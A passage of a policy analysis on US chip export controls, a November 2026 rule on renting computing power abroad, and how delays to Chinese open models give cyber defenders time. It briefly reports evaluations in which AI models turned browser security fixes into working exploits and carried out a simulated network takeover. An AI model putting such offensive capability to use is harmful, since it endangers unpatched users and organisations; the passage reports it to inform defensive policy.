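Chips may be the strongest point of control. Only a few manufacturers make advanced AI chips, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Chinese companies could still use them by renting computing power in other countries, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls a "path of least resistance" around the restrictions.

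### The American rule on renting chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed part of that gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. It is aimed at national security in general, and any effect on criminals who use open models would be a by-product.

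Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires a seller to get a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A company's location is determined by its parent's headquarters, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore also counts. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies there.

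The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips of about the same speed, or 2.7 times the limit. A customer just below the limit could do the same training in about five months instead of two. Today's leading models need much more computing, so the limit would slow their training more.

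A company could also get round the limit by renting below it at unconnected sites, because the limit applies to each data centre, or to several that work together as a unit. That would be awkward for training one large model but easy for running many copies of a finished one. The government has also allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that this gives Chinese developers high-end chips they could not otherwise get.

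The rule also formally ended a control on exporting the weights of some advanced American models. Officials had announced the control in January 2025 and later declined to enforce it. The control never covered published weights, so ending it makes no difference to open models.

Early signs suggest that the rule will delay Chinese developers but not stop them. Moonshot, which usually releases large models six months apart, expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The sources also said that Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, and that the rule could push the launch into 2027. But on 23 November, four days after the rule took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which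 it built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match much larger models.

Doubling the time between open model releases from six months to twelve would give defenders about three more months on average, if each new open model starts five months behind the best closed model and closed models keep improving steadily. With six months between releases, the lag grows from five months to eleven and averages eight. With twelve months, it grows to seventeen and averages eleven. The gain would be smaller if several developers released models at different times.

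Chip controls also need help from the providers of hosted models. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that distillation could undercut the controls. The House committees report that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and copy their abilities. One of the sources told The Business Times that better safeguards against this copying caused part of the GLM-5.5 delay. Blocking fraudulent accounts may therefore do more to contain misuse than banning individual offenders, since it delays a model that every offender could download.

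### Whether a few months are enough

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Project Glasswing was an attempt to do this, and by September 2026 its members had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

But attackers can use the fixes too. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the corrected code but had not yet sent the update to users. A browser maker can shorten that interval or keep the corrected code private until the update goes out. Makers of hospital equipment have a harder problem because their customers may take months to install an update.

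Critics can point out that large organisations seldom change anything important in four to seven months. Even DoorDash, a technology company with plenty of engineers, estimated that it would need six months to replace a single AI model built into a larger system. The coalition had more than three years between setting up its first patrol area in August 2008 and the steep fall in attacks in 2012.

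The head start is therefore long enough for only some repairs. The makers of a few widely used products, such as operating systems and browsers, can fix thousands of flaws in a few months. In that time, a hospital can disconnect its oldest machines from the office network and check that its backups work, but it probably cannot replace the machines.

After each new closed model is released, defenders have a limited time to prepare before open models catch up. If the lag AISI measured in July still holds, an open model could repeat GPT-6.2 Astra's takeover of a simulated company network between April and July 2027. Companies can give defenders more time by releasing a new model to them well before everyone else, which Anthropic could do while its general releases are on hold.

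AISI cautions that its measurements cover only hacking. Defenders may not have the same few months to prepare for an open model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus. The main defence against this is to screen DNA orders and the machines that make DNA, which can begin before any such model exists.
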